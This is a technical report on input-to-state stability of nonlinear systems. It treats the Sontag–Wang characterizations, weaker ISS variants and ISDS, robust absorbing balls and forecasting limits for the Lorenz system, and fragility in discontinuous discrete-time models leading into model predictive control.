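V now decreases wherever |x| > δ^{1/3}, so the state ends up within δ^{1/3} of the target. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant error δ holds the state at exactly that distance. An error of 0.001 can displace the state by 0.1, a hundred times its own size, while an error of 1,000 displaces it by only 10, because the restoring force −x³ is weak near the target and strong far from it.

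### The Sontag–Wang theorems

Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has a smooth ISS-Lyapunov function. We have just seen that such a function implies ISS. The proof of the converse constructs V from the ISS estimate alone, using a robustness margin that depends on the state.

We can replace the sum in the estimate with the larger of its two terms, which changes β and γ but not the property. Let ρ(r) = γ⁻¹(r/2), and suppose |d(t)| ≤ ρ(|x(t)|) at all times. Then γ(|d(t)|) ≤ |x(t)|/2. If M is the largest distance from the origin that the trajectory reaches, the estimate gives M ≤ max{β(|x₀|, 0), M/2}, so M ≤ β(|x₀|, 0). Once enough time has passed for β(M, t) to fall below M/2, the state stays within M/2. Applying the same argument from then on brings the state within M/4, then M/8, and so on. The time each halving takes depends only on the distance,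 not on the particular disturbance.

Every allowed disturbance has the form d = ρ(|x|)e(t) with |e(t)| ≤ 1. So all solutions of ẋ = f(x, ρ(|x|)e) converge to the target, uniformly over e. A converse Lyapunov theorem by Lin, Sontag and Wang then gives a single smooth V that decreases along all these solutions. This V satisfies V̇ ≤ −α₃(|x|) whenever |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), which is the implication form with χ = ρ⁻¹.

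The converse also holds, so ISS is equivalent to having such a margin ρ of class K∞. An ISS system therefore still converges to the target itself, not just to a region around it, if the model error is at most ρ(|x|). For ẋ = −x³ + d, the margin can be ρ(|x|) = c|x|³ for any constant 0 < c < 1, which agrees with the previous section.

The second theorem characterizes ISS by the behavior of trajectories. A system has an asymptotic gain if there is a class K∞ function γ such that every trajectory eventually comes arbitrarily close to the ball of radius γ(‖d‖) and stays there. Sontag and Wang (1996) proved in *New characterizations of input-to-state stability* that a system is ISS exactly when it has an asymptotic gain and the undisturbed system is stable, meaning that trajectories starting close to the target stay close.

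This is surprising because an asymptotic gain gives no common bound on how long the state takes to settle. Infinitely many disturbances satisfy |d| ≤ δ, and the settling time could differ for each. If those times had no upper limit, no β could exist. Proving that they have one is hard, according to Sontag's lecture, because the set of velocities that the disturbance can produce need not be convex. The proof shows that trajectories of the original system can approximate those of a convex version over infinite time. For additive errors of size at most δ, the set of velocities is a ball, which is already convex.

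Dashkovskiy and colleagues list a still weaker condition that, together with stability of the undisturbed system, is enough for ISS. Each trajectory need only come within a distance of the origin given by some class K function of ‖d‖, and may leave again. An engineer who knows the undisturbed system is stable can therefore establish ISS from ultimate bounds, without analyzing the transient. The theorem guarantees that a β exists but does not provide one.

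### Why global stability is not enough

Suppose that the undisturbed system converges to the target from every starting point. In *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, Dashkovskiy (2025) asks whether, under a disturbance, solutions still exist at all times and stay bounded, whether a small disturbance has a small effect, and whether the effect fades if the disturbance does. The answer to each question is yes for linear systems but can be no for nonlinear ones.

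Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the example ẋ = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u. Without input, every trajectory converges exponentially to 0. With the constant input u = 1 and the start x₀ = 2, the state reaches infinity at time ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The state can also grow without bound when the input tends to zero. An example is ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u, which the first section described under constant inputs. With the input u(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), its trajectory from x₀ = √2 is x(t) = √(2t + 2).

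In both examples, a factor that grows with the state multiplies the input. Additive errors can do similar damage if the restoring force is weak far from the target. With additive errors, V̇ is at most −|∇V|(m(x) − |d|), where m is the decrease margin. A Lyapunov function therefore proves ISS if its margin grows without limit with the distance from the target, though V may first need a rescaling that leaves the margin unchanged. If the margin stays bounded along some sequence of states going to infinity, a large enough error can make V increase at states arbitrarily far from the target, so this V does not prove ISS.

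For the system ẋ = −arctan x + d with V = x², the margin is |arctan x|, which increases with distance from the target but never reaches π/2 ≈ 1.571. If |d| ≤ δ < π/2, every trajectory ends up within tan δ of the target. This distance is 1.56 for δ = 1, 14.1 for δ = 1.5 and about 1,256 for δ = 1.57. A constant error of π/2 or more drives every trajectory to infinity, so no class K∞ gain exists and the system is not ISS.

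The system ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) + d is more fragile. It also converges from every start when d = 0, but its margin |x|/(1 + x²) peaks at 0.5 when |x| = 1 and then falls back towards zero. For δ < 0.5, the margin equals δ at the two radii

(1 ± √(1 − 4δ²))/(2δ).

For δ = 0.1, the inner and outer radii are about 0.101 and 9.9. Trajectories that start within 9.9 stay there and end up within 0.101 for any error within its bound. Under a constant error of 0.1, every trajectory that starts above 9.9 diverges to infinity. Even a very small constant error makes trajectories diverge if they start far enough away, because the outer radius is finite, roughly 1/δ. A certificate of global convergence for the undisturbed model does not reveal this divergence.

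We can sometimes restore ISS by changing the controller. Sontag's example is ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u. The controller u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinearity and leaves ẋ = −x, but adding an actuator error d to u gives ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d, which is not ISS. Subtracting x from the control changes this to ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d. The restoring term now has size |x|(x² + 2), which exceeds (x² + 1)|d| wherever |x| ≥ |d| and x ≠ 0, so the state ends up within ‖d‖ of the target. Sontag proved in 1989 that such a redesign is possible for every system that is linear in its control and can be globally stabilized by a smooth controller. The theorem covers errors in the control signal, but model errors can also enter where the control cannot act.

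### Weaker versions

Many useful systems are not ISS, and control theorists have defined several weaker properties for them.

Local ISS requires the estimate only for initial states within some distance r₀ of the equilibrium and disturbances no larger than some δ₀. For continuous-time systems with a locally Lipschitz f, every asymptotically stable equilibrium is locally ISS, so small errors have small effects near it. This can fail for discontinuous systems. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of r₀ and δ₀, which the definition does not specify. For ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) + d, we can take δ₀ = 0.1 and r₀ = 9.8. For the cubic ẋ = −x + x³ + d of the previous section, δ₀ must be below 0.385.

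Practical ISS adds a constant k to the right-hand side. The state then ends up within γ(δ) + k, so even a perfect model guarantees only a region of radius k. Systems that satisfy f̂(x)·x ≤ α − β|x|² for positive numbers α and β, the condition for an absorbing ball from the first section, have this property. If we add an error d with |d| ≤ δ, the product d·x is at most β|x|²/2 + δ²/(2β), and so

d|x|²/dt ≤ 2α + δ²/β − β|x|².

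The final distance is at most √(2α/β) + δ/β. The error enlarges the region by at most δ/β, whatever the trajectories do inside it.

ISS relative to a set replaces the distance from the target point by the distance from a compact set A. It guarantees that the state ends up within γ(δ) of A, which is a natural requirement if A is a periodic orbit or a chaotic attractor. Sontag notes that practical ISS is equivalent to ISS relative to a compact attractor. (Input-to-state safety, a related property, limits how far a disturbance can push the state out of a safe set.)

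Colonius and Kliemann define ISS for a compact invariant set and study how an attractor disappears as the disturbance grows. They connect its disappearance to a merger with a control set, which is roughly a region where the disturbance can steer the state from any point to any other. In the cubic example, an error of size 0.2 can push the state in either direction wherever |x − x³| < 0.2, which holds for |x| < 0.209 and for 0.879 < |x| < 1.088. These regions grow with δ and merge at the system's tolerance threshold of 0.385.

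Integral ISS measures a disturbance by its accumulated size. The estimate is

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ σ(|d(s)|)ds,

with α and σ of class K∞. If the integral stays finite over all time, the state stays bounded and converges to the target. Under a constant error the integral grows forever and the estimate eventually gives no information. Integral ISS therefore suits a gust or a short fault better than a wrong drag coefficient. Angeli, Sontag and Wang (1999), in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, show that it is equivalent to global asymptotic stability of the undisturbed system together with bounded states for every disturbance of finite "energy".

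The Lyapunov condition for integral ISS is the dissipation form, except that α need only be positive away from zero and may level off or even decrease. For ẋ = −arctan x + d, Sontag uses V = x arctan x, whose slope never exceeds π/2, so V̇ ≤ −(arctan x)² + (π/2)|d|. For ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) + d, the function V = ln(1 + x²) gives V̇ ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²)² + |d|. Both systems are therefore integral ISS, although constant errors can drive their states to infinity.

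Sontag's practical example is a robot arm that rotates and extends, with a standard controller that moves it to a fixed reference position. Certain bounded, time-varying references excite a nonlinear resonance that destabilizes the arm, so it is not ISS. An estimate based on the arm's mechanical energy shows that it is integral ISS, so references with finite energy do not destabilize it.

### When the gain is unknown or too large

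ISS can be criticized for requiring only that a gain exist. Sontag says that the theory concerns qualitative questions of existence, not exact values. But a drone that ends up within a kilometer of its target satisfies the definition as well as one that ends up within a centimeter. Grüne (2002) makes a similar point about the characterizations, which state that a system is stable if and only if a Lyapunov function exists, while many applications need numbers.

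The estimate also ignores when a disturbance occurred, since it bounds the present state by the largest disturbance so far. After a gust, the bound never falls below γ of the gust's peak strength unless we reapply the estimate from a starting time after the gust.

Grüne, in *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*, addresses both problems with a variant called input-to-state dynamical stability (ISDS). It requires

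|x(t)| ≤ max{μ(σ(|x₀|), t), sup μ(γ(|d(τ)|), t − τ)},

where the supremum runs over all past times τ ≤ t. Here σ and γ are class K∞ functions, and μ(r, t) is a class KL function that also follows its own one-variable dynamics, so that running it for time t and then for time s is the same as running it for t + s. A disturbance of size |d(τ)| at time τ counts as if the state had been at distance γ(|d(τ)|) at that moment, and its effect then decays at the rate that μ specifies.

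For ẋ = −x³ + d, Grüne obtains the gain γ(r) = (4r/3)^{1/3} and the decay equation μ̇ = −μ³/4. A disturbance of strength 0.75 therefore gives a bound of 1 on the displacement it causes, and this bound takes 198 time units to fall to 0.1 after the disturbance ends. The decay is slow because the restoring term −x³ is weak near the origin.

Every ISS system is also ISDS, and Grüne proves that the ISDS gain can be any gain strictly larger than the ISS gain. The two properties differ in their Lyapunov functions. Grüne (2004) sets out to prove a converse theorem that preserves the decay rate and the gains up to an arbitrarily small ε, and the construction achieves this with functions that are smooth away from the target.

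A smaller gain comes with a slower guaranteed decay. For ẋ = −x + d and V = |x|, Grüne's formulas give a gain of r/λ and a decay of e^{−(1−λ)t} for any λ between 0 and 1. If |d| ≤ δ, choosing λ = 0.5 guarantees that the state ends up within 2δ of the origin, and the bound on the initial state's effect halves about every 1.4 time units. With λ = 0.9, the final distance bound drops to about 1.11δ, but the halving time rises to about 7 time units.

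ISDS also gives an explicit robustness margin. If the model error is at most the larger of γ⁻¹(|x|) and a constant k₀, the state ends up within γ(k₀) of the target. For ẋ = −x³ + d, this allows an error of up to 0.75|x|³ far from the target and up to k₀ near it. With k₀ = 0.001, the guaranteed final distance is 0.110. The true worst case is at least 0.1, since a constant error of 0.001 holds the state at that distance.

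This resolves the objection only if we already have a good Lyapunov function. Grüne's theorem guarantees that some V represents nearly the best gain, but the gain we get from the formulas is only as good as the V we put into them. For the two-variable linear example of the previous section, the quadratic V obtained from Q = I gives an ISDS gain of about 520r/λ, so it is just as pessimistic here.

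## A chaotic example: the Lorenz system with a wrong model

The Lorenz system is a good test of how much a certificate can say about a system that nobody can forecast. Its equations are

ẋ = σ(y − x), ẏ = x(ρ − z) − y, ż = xy − bz,

usually with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and b = 8/3. They are a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. *Extension of Lorenz Unpredictability* by Akhmet and Fen (2015) explains the variables: x is proportional to the speed at which the fluid circulates, y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z to the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. At the usual parameter values the system is chaotic.

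### The absorbing ball

Let V = x² + y² + (z − σ − ρ)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Along trajectories,

V̇ = 20x(y − x) + 2y(x(28 − z) − y) + 2(z − 38)(xy − bz).

The second product contributes −2xyz and the third +2xyz, so the cubic terms cancel. The terms in xy cancel as well, because their coefficients are 20, 56 and −76. This second cancellation is the reason for centring V at z = σ + ρ. With w = z − 38, what remains is

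V̇ = −2(10x² + y² + bw² + 38bw).

Only the last term can make V rise. Let R = √V be the distance from the centre. Since 10x² ≥ x², the bracket is at least R² + (b − 1)w² + 38bw. Completing the square in w shows that the last two terms together are never below −c, where

c = b²(σ + ρ)²/(4(b − 1)) ≈ 1540.

Therefore V̇ ≤ −2(V − c), and V(t) ≤ c + (V(0) − c)e^{−2t} for every trajectory that starts outside the ball of radius √c ≈ 39.2. A state that starts 1,000 units from the centre is within 40 units after at most 4.9 time units. Any larger ball with the same centre is absorbing. Hayden, Olson and Titi (2010), in *Discrete Data Assimilation in the Lorenz and 2D Navier–Stokes Equations*, use the same bound and point out the same cancellation of the nonlinear terms.

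This V cannot give a smaller radius, because V̇ is zero at the points (0, ±24.8, 7.6), which lie on the sphere of radius √c. A different proof could not shrink a ball with this centre by much either. The origin is an equilibrium of the Lorenz equations and lies 38 units from the centre, so every absorbing ball around (0, 0, 38) has a radius of at least 38.

The ball also contains much more than the butterfly. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) distinguishes the butterfly from the global attractor, which contains all bounded motion of the system, including the equilibria. Warwick Tucker needed a computer-assisted proof to show that the butterfly exists, while proving that the absorbing ball exists takes half a page of algebra.

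### Adding a bounded error

Suppose that the real system has an additional velocity d with |d| ≤ δ. By the decrease-margin inequality, this adds at most 2Rδ to V̇, so that

Ṙ ≤ −R + c/R + δ.

The right-hand side is negative when R exceeds

(δ + √(δ² + 4c))/2.

The new radius is about 44.6 for δ = 10 and about 114 for δ = 100. For small errors it grows by δ/2, and it never exceeds √c + δ, so the Lorenz system is practically ISS.

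A constant error shows how much of the radius's growth actually occurs. If d has size 10 and points down the z-axis, a trajectory that starts on the axis stays on it and settles at z = −3.75, 41.75 units from the centre. The smallest radius that works for all errors of size 10 is therefore between 41.75 and 44.6.

Akhmet and Fen prove a general theorem of this type for sufficiently small bounded disturbances. They check its conditions for the Lorenz equations only when ρ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, using a V centred at the origin. For these ρ, every undisturbed trajectory converges to the origin, so the undisturbed system is not chaotic. Moving the centre to (0, 0, σ + ρ) removes both the restriction on ρ and the need for small disturbances.

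Their simulations show that an absorbing ball determines little about the motion inside it. They take a Lorenz system with ρ = 0.35, which has a stable equilibrium, and add terms computed from a second, chaotic Lorenz system. The first system then becomes chaotic too, and neighbouring trajectories separate but remain bounded. A model that predicts a steady state can therefore give a correct bound on the state and still be wrong about how the state moves within that bound.

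### Forecasts fail long before the ball does

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. The Lorenz system has three exponents, one for each independent direction, which *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) computes as 0.905, approximately zero, and −14.572. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) separately computes the largest as 0.906 ± 0.001, using b = 2.66.

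The exponents add up to about −13.67, which equals −(σ + 1 + b), the rate at which the equations change volumes. The volume of a small cloud of starting states shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 per time unit, while the cloud grows longer in one direction. Nearby states can separate yet stay inside the ball because the cloud becomes a thin sheet that stretches and folds there.

With an exponent near 0.9, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ reaches 1 after about ln(10⁶)/0.905 ≈ 15 time units. A persistent model error δ has almost the same effect. If the forecast error e starts at zero and grows roughly as ė = 0.905e + δ, it reaches 1 after ln(1 + 0.905/δ)/0.905 time units.

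| Error bound δ | Radius of the absorbing ball | Time until the forecast is off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 39.246 | 23 |
| 0.000001 | 39.246 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 39.247 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 0.1 |

The times are rough because the separation rate varies from place to place. Near the origin it is about 11.8, thirteen times the average. An error of 10 makes forecasting pointless but enlarges the ball by only 14%.

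Rounding limits forecasts even when the equations are exact. In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) find that each additional decimal digit of precision extends a reliable computation of the logistic map, x⁺ = 4x(1 − x), by only about 3.3 steps. An explicit formula for the solution does no better than step-by-step iteration, because it multiplies the rounding error in the initial state by 2ⁿ after n steps. For the Lorenz system, a computation with sixteen digits stays reliable for about 40 time units.

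Magri and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent neural network on Lorenz data, an echo state network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). On average over 100 test intervals, their forecasts stayed accurate for 5.5 and 4.0 Lyapunov times respectively, where one Lyapunov time is 1/0.905 ≈ 1.1 time units. After that the networks lost the trajectory but still drew the butterfly, with largest exponents of 0.907 and 0.873. Nothing in these experiments proves that the networks stay bounded from other starts. (Some neural models have boundedness built in.)

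Hayden and colleagues prove that the distance between a trajectory on the global attractor and any other trajectory grows by at most a factor of e^{(√c − 1)t}, which is about e^{38t}. If a forecast starts with an error of 10⁻⁶, this bound guarantees that the error stays below 1 for only 0.36 time units, whereas on average it stays below 1 for 15. The growth factor and the absorbing ball come from the same c and the same cancellation, which bound the state almost exactly but the difference between two states only very loosely.

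### Incremental stability and contraction

A forecast that stays accurate forever requires a stronger property than confinement. A system is incrementally stable if the distance between any two of its trajectories satisfies

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ β(|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|, t)

for one class KL function β. All pairs of trajectories then converge to each other. Ordinary stability, by contrast, compares each trajectory with a fixed target.

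Contraction is the usual way to prove it. In its simplest form, it requires a number μ > 0 such that

(p − q)·(f̂(p) − f̂(q)) ≤ −μ|p − q|²

for all states p and q. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^{−μt}. (More general versions replace the ordinary distance with one that depends on the location.) If the real system has an error of size at most δ, the distance e between the real trajectory and the model's satisfies ė ≤ −μe + δ. The forecast error therefore ends up at or below δ/μ and stays there, however long the forecast runs.

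No chaotic system of the form ẋ = f̂(x) with bounded trajectories can have this property. Compare a trajectory x(t) with its own later course x(t + s), which is also a trajectory because the equations do not depend on time. If the trajectory stays in a region of diameter D, incremental stability gives

|x(t + s) − x(t)| ≤ β(D, t)

for every s ≥ 0. The right-hand side tends to zero, so the state at time t is already close to all later states, and the trajectory must converge to a single point. That point is an equilibrium, and every other trajectory converges to it too. Incremental stability therefore rules out chaos, and even two separate equilibria. The Lorenz system has three: the origin and the points (±8.49, ±8.49, 27), with equal signs.

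Confinement is a much weaker requirement, because the inequality V̇ ≤ −2(V − c) only makes distant states move inward and does not restrict how two states inside the ball move relative to each other.

Part of the Lorenz system is contracting, though. Suppose we measure x(t) continuously and feed it into a copy of the equations for y and z. Let p and q be the differences between the copy's y and z and the real ones. Then

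ṗ = −p − xq, q̇ = xp − bq,

and the terms with x cancel in the derivative of p² + q², which leaves −2p² − 2bq². The copy converges to the real y and z at a rate of at least e^{−t}, whatever x does. If the equations for y and z contain an error of size δ, the final difference is at most δ. A steady supply of measurements thus restores what chaos destroys.

Hayden and colleagues study measurements of x that arrive at intervals of length h. In numerical experiments the copy converges for h up to 0.175, over 1,300 times the largest h their proof covers, which is about 0.000129. Law, Shukla and Stuart (2012), in *Analysis of the 3DVAR Filter for the Partially Observed Lorenz '63 Model*, add random noise to the measurements. They prove that a simple filter recovers from a large initial error, and eventually has an average error of the order of the noise, if it gives enough weight to the data and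 the interval is short enough.

### Errors that grow with distance

So far the error has had the same bound everywhere, and this V could tolerate it because its margin R − c/R grows roughly in proportion to R. V may not tolerate an error that grows as fast as the margin or faster.

Suppose first that |d| ≤ γR. Then V decreases wherever (1 − γ)R² > c, so for γ < 1 a ball of radius √(c/(1 − γ)) replaces the original. For γ ≥ 1 the proof gives no bound. A wrong value of ρ causes an error of this kind, (ρ_true − ρ)x in the equation for ẏ, so this test could not use a model with ρ = 28 to show that a real system with ρ = 30 stays bounded. But the real system also has an absorbing ball. The bound that Law, Shukla and Stuart use holds for all σ and b above 1 and every positive ρ. For ρ = 30 the centre moves to z = 40 and the radius becomes 41.3. The test fails because it keeps the old centre and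 ignores the direction of the error.

Now let the error grow quadratically, |d| ≤ εR². V decreases where

ε < 1/R − c/R³.

The right-hand side is largest at R = √(3c) ≈ 68, where it equals 2/(3√3·√c) ≈ 0.0098. If ε is larger than this, the worst error can make V rise on every sphere outside the original ball, and this V gives no guarantee. If ε is smaller, V is guaranteed to decrease only between two radii, as in the cubic example of the second section, so the guarantee no longer covers every starting point, only those within the larger radius. For ε = 0.005 the radii are 44.5 and 191.6, so trajectories that start within 191.6 of the centre end up within 44.5 of it. For ε = 0.009 the radii are 55.5 and 90.

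One might hope that this is only a weakness of the proof, and that the real system remains bounded from everywhere if ε is small enough. It need not. Consider the specific error εx² added to ẋ:

ẋ = σ(y − x) + εx².

Some trajectories of this system reach infinity in finite time for every ε > 0, however small.

To prove it, we first bound y independently of x. Let Q = y² + (z − ρ)² and u = z − ρ. The terms that contain x cancel in the derivative of Q, which leaves

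Q̇ = −2y² − 2bu² − 2bρu ≤ −2Q + b²ρ²/(2(b − 1)).

So Q can never rise above the larger of its starting value and b²ρ²/(4(b − 1)) ≈ 836. The error does not affect this argument, because it acts only on ẋ. A trajectory that starts with y = 0 and z = 28 therefore has |y| ≤ M = 28.92 for as long as it exists, even if x is enormous. It follows that

ẋ ≥ εx² − σx − σM.

If x starts above the larger root of the right-hand side, it keeps increasing, and the quadratic term eventually dominates. The growth rate is then roughly proportional to x², so x reaches infinity in finite time, as 1/(T − t) does.

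For ε = 0.001 the root is about 10,029. A trajectory that starts at x = 20,000, y = 0, z = 28 reaches infinity before t = 0.07. On the butterfly, where |x| is at most about 20, the error is no larger than 0.4. Measurements taken there would agree well with the model and would not reveal that the real system has no global absorbing set.

The direction of the error again affects how much can be proved. The error εx² changes V̇ by 2εx³, and the proof needs only −2x² of the −20x² term in V̇. The inequality V̇ ≤ −2(V − c) therefore still holds as long as the change is at most 18x² in size, which is true for |x| ≤ 9/ε. For ε = 0.005, every trajectory that starts within 1,800 units of the centre approaches the original ball of radius 39.2. The bound based only on the error's size covers starts within 191.6 units and allows a final distance of 44.5. Trajectories that start at y = 0, z = 28 and x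 above 2,029 diverge, so 1,800 is close to the true limit in that direction.

### Finding the bounds automatically

The derivation of the ball relied on a lucky choice of V and some algebra. *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems* (Röbenack, Voßwinkel and Richter, 2018) automates the algebra with quantifier elimination, which takes a statement about all values of some variables and returns an equivalent condition on the remaining ones. For example, "x² + px + q > 0 for every x" becomes p² < 4q. For the Lorenz system, the statement is that V̇ < 0 at every state with V above r², and the remaining variables are r and the system's parameters.

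With the V used above, the computation took about a quarter of a second. The simplified result contains the condition 4(b − 1)r² ≥ b²(σ + ρ)², and the smallest r that satisfies it is the radius √c that G. A. Leonov and colleagues derived in 1987. The output is equivalent to the input, so no smaller radius works with this V. The result also covers other parameter values, such as b < 2 with 2σ > b, where the radius is σ + ρ and the sphere passes through the origin.

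They then let the centre move along the z-axis. For the usual parameters, a ball exists if the centre lies between 38 − 2√10 and 38 + 2√10, about 31.7 to 44.3. Outside this interval, the leftover xy terms outweigh −10x² − y² in some direction. The smallest ball is centred at z ≈ 36.12 and has radius 38.16, slightly less than 39.2.

Ellipsoids were harder because Röbenack and colleagues expected that leaving all the parameters free would produce expressions too large to solve. They instead drew the shape at random and used quantifier elimination only to check whether a given size works. The best ellipsoid they found, x² + 1.62(y² + (z − 32.83)²) ≤ 43.956², has 13% less volume than the standard ball. Since every trajectory approaches each of the certified ellipsoids, it also approaches their overlap, which fits the attractor more closely than any one ellipsoid does. Giacomini and Neukirch,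 in *Integrals of motion and the shape of the attractor*, report earlier bounds of this kind that combine a sphere, a cylinder, two parabolic sheets, an ellipsoid and a cone.

The method requires too much computation for large problems. In the worst case, the running time of one of its standard algorithms grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Even with three state variables and a movable centre, leaving the system's parameters free produced an 868-kilobyte formula that the software could not simplify.

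The random search never found a valid ellipsoid with different weights on y² and (z − z₀)², because V̇ then contains a multiple of xyz, which outgrows every quadratic term far from the centre and is positive in half of all directions. If the true coefficient of xz in ẏ is −1.01 instead of −1, the cubic terms no longer cancel in V̇ for the standard V, and V rises at some states about 2,000 units from the centre. Giving (z − z₀)² a weight of 1.01 and moving z₀ to 38/1.01 cancels the xyz and xy terms again, so the real system still has an absorbing ellipsoid. If the error is instead a term εx² in ẋ, no choice of V works, because trajectories diverge.

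### When the absorbing set is too large

For errors of constant size, then, the Lorenz system has an absorbing ball at every δ, and in that sense its tolerance is unlimited. But a ball is useful only if the states in it are acceptable. Suppose that states up to 45 units from the centre are known to be safe, perhaps because nobody has tested the equipment beyond that. With this V, the ball of radius 45 is robustly invariant if

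δ ≤ 45 − c/45 ≈ 10.8.

At δ = 15 the certified radius is 47.5. All trajectories still end up in a bounded set, but that set now includes states that may be unsafe. The bound is partly pessimistic, but under a constant downward error larger than 18.7, a trajectory on the z-axis does settle more than 45 units from the centre. The true tolerance for this requirement therefore lies between 10.8 and 18.7.

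The exit argument for sublevel sets gives the same limit if the error bound itself is known to hold only up to a distance of 45. For δ = 15, the proof does not rule out a trajectory leaving the ball, and outside it the error might grow like εx².

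## Stable systems that tolerate no error, and the role of continuity

Every system so far that converged to its target under the nominal model also tolerated some error there. A small enough δ left the state close to the target, at least for starts in a bounded region. A discontinuous model, in which two almost equal states can have very different successors, may lack even this. Lazar, Heemels and Teel (2009), in *Lyapunov Functions, Stability and Input-to-State Stability Subtleties for Discrete-Time Discontinuous Systems*, give an example with one variable:

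x⁺ = 0 if x ≤ 1, and x⁺ = 1 if x > 1.

Every trajectory reaches 0 within two steps, because a state above 1 moves to 1 and then to 0. Suppose the real system adds a constant error ε > 0 at each step. A state above 1 then moves to 1 + ε, which is still above 1, so it stays there. Using a more accurate model to reduce ε from 0.1 to 0.000001 only moves the resting point from 1.1 to 1.000001, which is still more than 1 away from the target. The tolerance threshold is therefore zero for starts above 1.

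### Why the certificate fails

The nominal model does have a Lyapunov function V(x), the sum of the distances from the target along the trajectory starting at x. It equals |x| for x ≤ 1 and |x| + 1 for x > 1. V falls by exactly |x| at every step, but it jumps from 1 to 2 at x = 1. At the state 1 + ε, the nominal step moves the state to 1 and lowers V by 1 + ε. The error then moves the state back across the jump to 1 + ε, which raises V by the same amount.

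In continuous time, an error of size δ adds at most |∇V|δ to the rate of change of V. In discrete time, an error d changes the next value of V by V(f̂(x) + d) − V(f̂(x)), which is guaranteed to be small for small d only if V is continuous at f̂(x).

For this system, no continuous V can fall by at least α(|x|) at each step, where α is continuous and positive away from zero. A state x slightly above 1 moves to 1, so such a V would satisfy V(x) − V(1) ≥ α(x). As x approaches 1 from above, the left-hand side would tend to zero and the right-hand side to α(1) > 0, which is a contradiction.

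The minimum decrease α is essential here. The function |x| is continuous and falls at every state except the target, but for x > 1 it falls only by x − 1, which can be arbitrarily small. With a discontinuous model, checking only that V(x⁺) < V(x) does not even prove convergence. For example, if states above 1 moved halfway towards 1 and all others moved to 0, |x| would still fall at every state except 0, but a trajectory starting at 2 would approach 1 and never reach 0.

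If V is continuous and falls by at least α(|x|) at each step of the nominal model, the system tolerates some error. On a bounded sublevel set V ≤ c, an error of size δ can raise the next value of V by at most ω(δ), which tends to zero with δ. States in the set with V ≥ c/2 are bounded away from the target, so V falls there by at least a fixed amount a > 0. If ω(δ) is below both a and c/2, no state in the set can leave it. The argument does not require f̂ to be continuous.

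Christopher Kellett and Andrew Teel proved in 2005 that the converse also holds. A stable discrete-time system has a continuous Lyapunov function if and only if it tolerates some error, though that error may have to shrink as the state approaches the target. Any system with a continuous Lyapunov function also has a smooth one. Stable systems with a continuous f̂ always have a continuous Lyapunov function, so only a discontinuous model can be stable and tolerate no error.

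This suggests a quick way to find fragile systems. If a continuous V falls by at least α(|x|) at every step, by continuity it must also fall from a jump state to every limit of the successors of nearby states. In the example, successors of states near x = 1 approach both 0 and 1, so V(1) would have to be less than itself. More generally, we can enlarge the system by allowing all these limits as successors at every jump. If some trajectory of the enlarged system does not converge to the target, no continuous Lyapunov function exists.

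### When a discontinuous Lyapunov function is enough

A jump in V does no harm if the state never lands close to it. Suppose we change the successor of states above 1 from 1 to 0.9. Summing the distances again gives a V that jumps at x = 1, but the nominal successors are now only 0 and 0.9. An error of at most 0.1 cannot carry 0.9 past 1, so the state is within δ of the target from the second step on. A constant error slightly larger than 0.1 creates a resting point just above 1, so the tolerance threshold is exactly 0.1, the distance between the nominal successor 0.9 and the jump.

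This system also has a continuous Lyapunov function, |x|, which now falls by at least |x|/10 at each step. A discontinuous V is not evidence that a system is fragile, because the same system may also have a continuous one.

One can also skip continuity and include the disturbance in the condition on V from the start. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, prove that a discrete-time system is ISS if and only if some V, bounded above and below by class K∞ functions of |x|, satisfies

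V(f(x, d)) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

with α of class K∞ and σ of class K. Neither f nor V needs to be continuous. The system of Lazar and colleagues fails this test for every V. At the resting point 1 + ε the value of V does not change, so α(1 + ε) ≤ σ(ε), and letting ε tend to zero would give α(1) ≤ 0.

The implication form, which requires V to fall only where |x| ≥ χ(|d|), does not guarantee input-to-state stability for discontinuous discrete-time systems. Grüne and Kellett give a counterexample that, under the constant disturbance 1, sends x to 1/x if 0 < x < 1 and to 1/(2x) if x ≥ 1. It satisfies the implication form with V = |x|, because V falls by at least half wherever |x| ≥ |d|. But a trajectory that starts at 0.5 continues with 2, 0.25, 4, 0.125 and 8, and its peaks keep doubling. This can happen because the implication form does not restrict the next state when |x| < 1, so the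 state can jump from there to any distance.

Their remedy is to add a bound on V(f(x, d)) for states inside the ball. They also prove that this bound follows if f is continuous in d at d = 0, uniformly over bounded sets of states. An additive model error always meets this condition because it changes the next state by exactly |d|. The implication form is therefore sufficient for the errors in this report, provided that V decreases under the disturbed dynamics and not just under f̂.

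### Model predictive control

Discontinuous models are common in practice because many controllers switch between actions. One such controller is model predictive control (MPC), which Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, describes as common in industry, especially in chemical processing. At each step, the controller measures the state, uses a model to find the sequence of N inputs with the lowest predicted cost, and applies only the first input.

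The predicted cost is the sum of a stage cost ℓ(x, u) for each step and a terminal cost V_f for the last predicted state. A terminal constraint usually requires that last state to lie in a set around the target. Engineers choose this set so that a simple known controller keeps the state inside it and lowers V_f by at least the stage cost at every step.

The optimal cost then works as a Lyapunov function. After one step, the remaining N − 1 inputs followed by one input from the simple controller form a valid plan. Its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost of the step just taken, and optimizing again cannot increase it.

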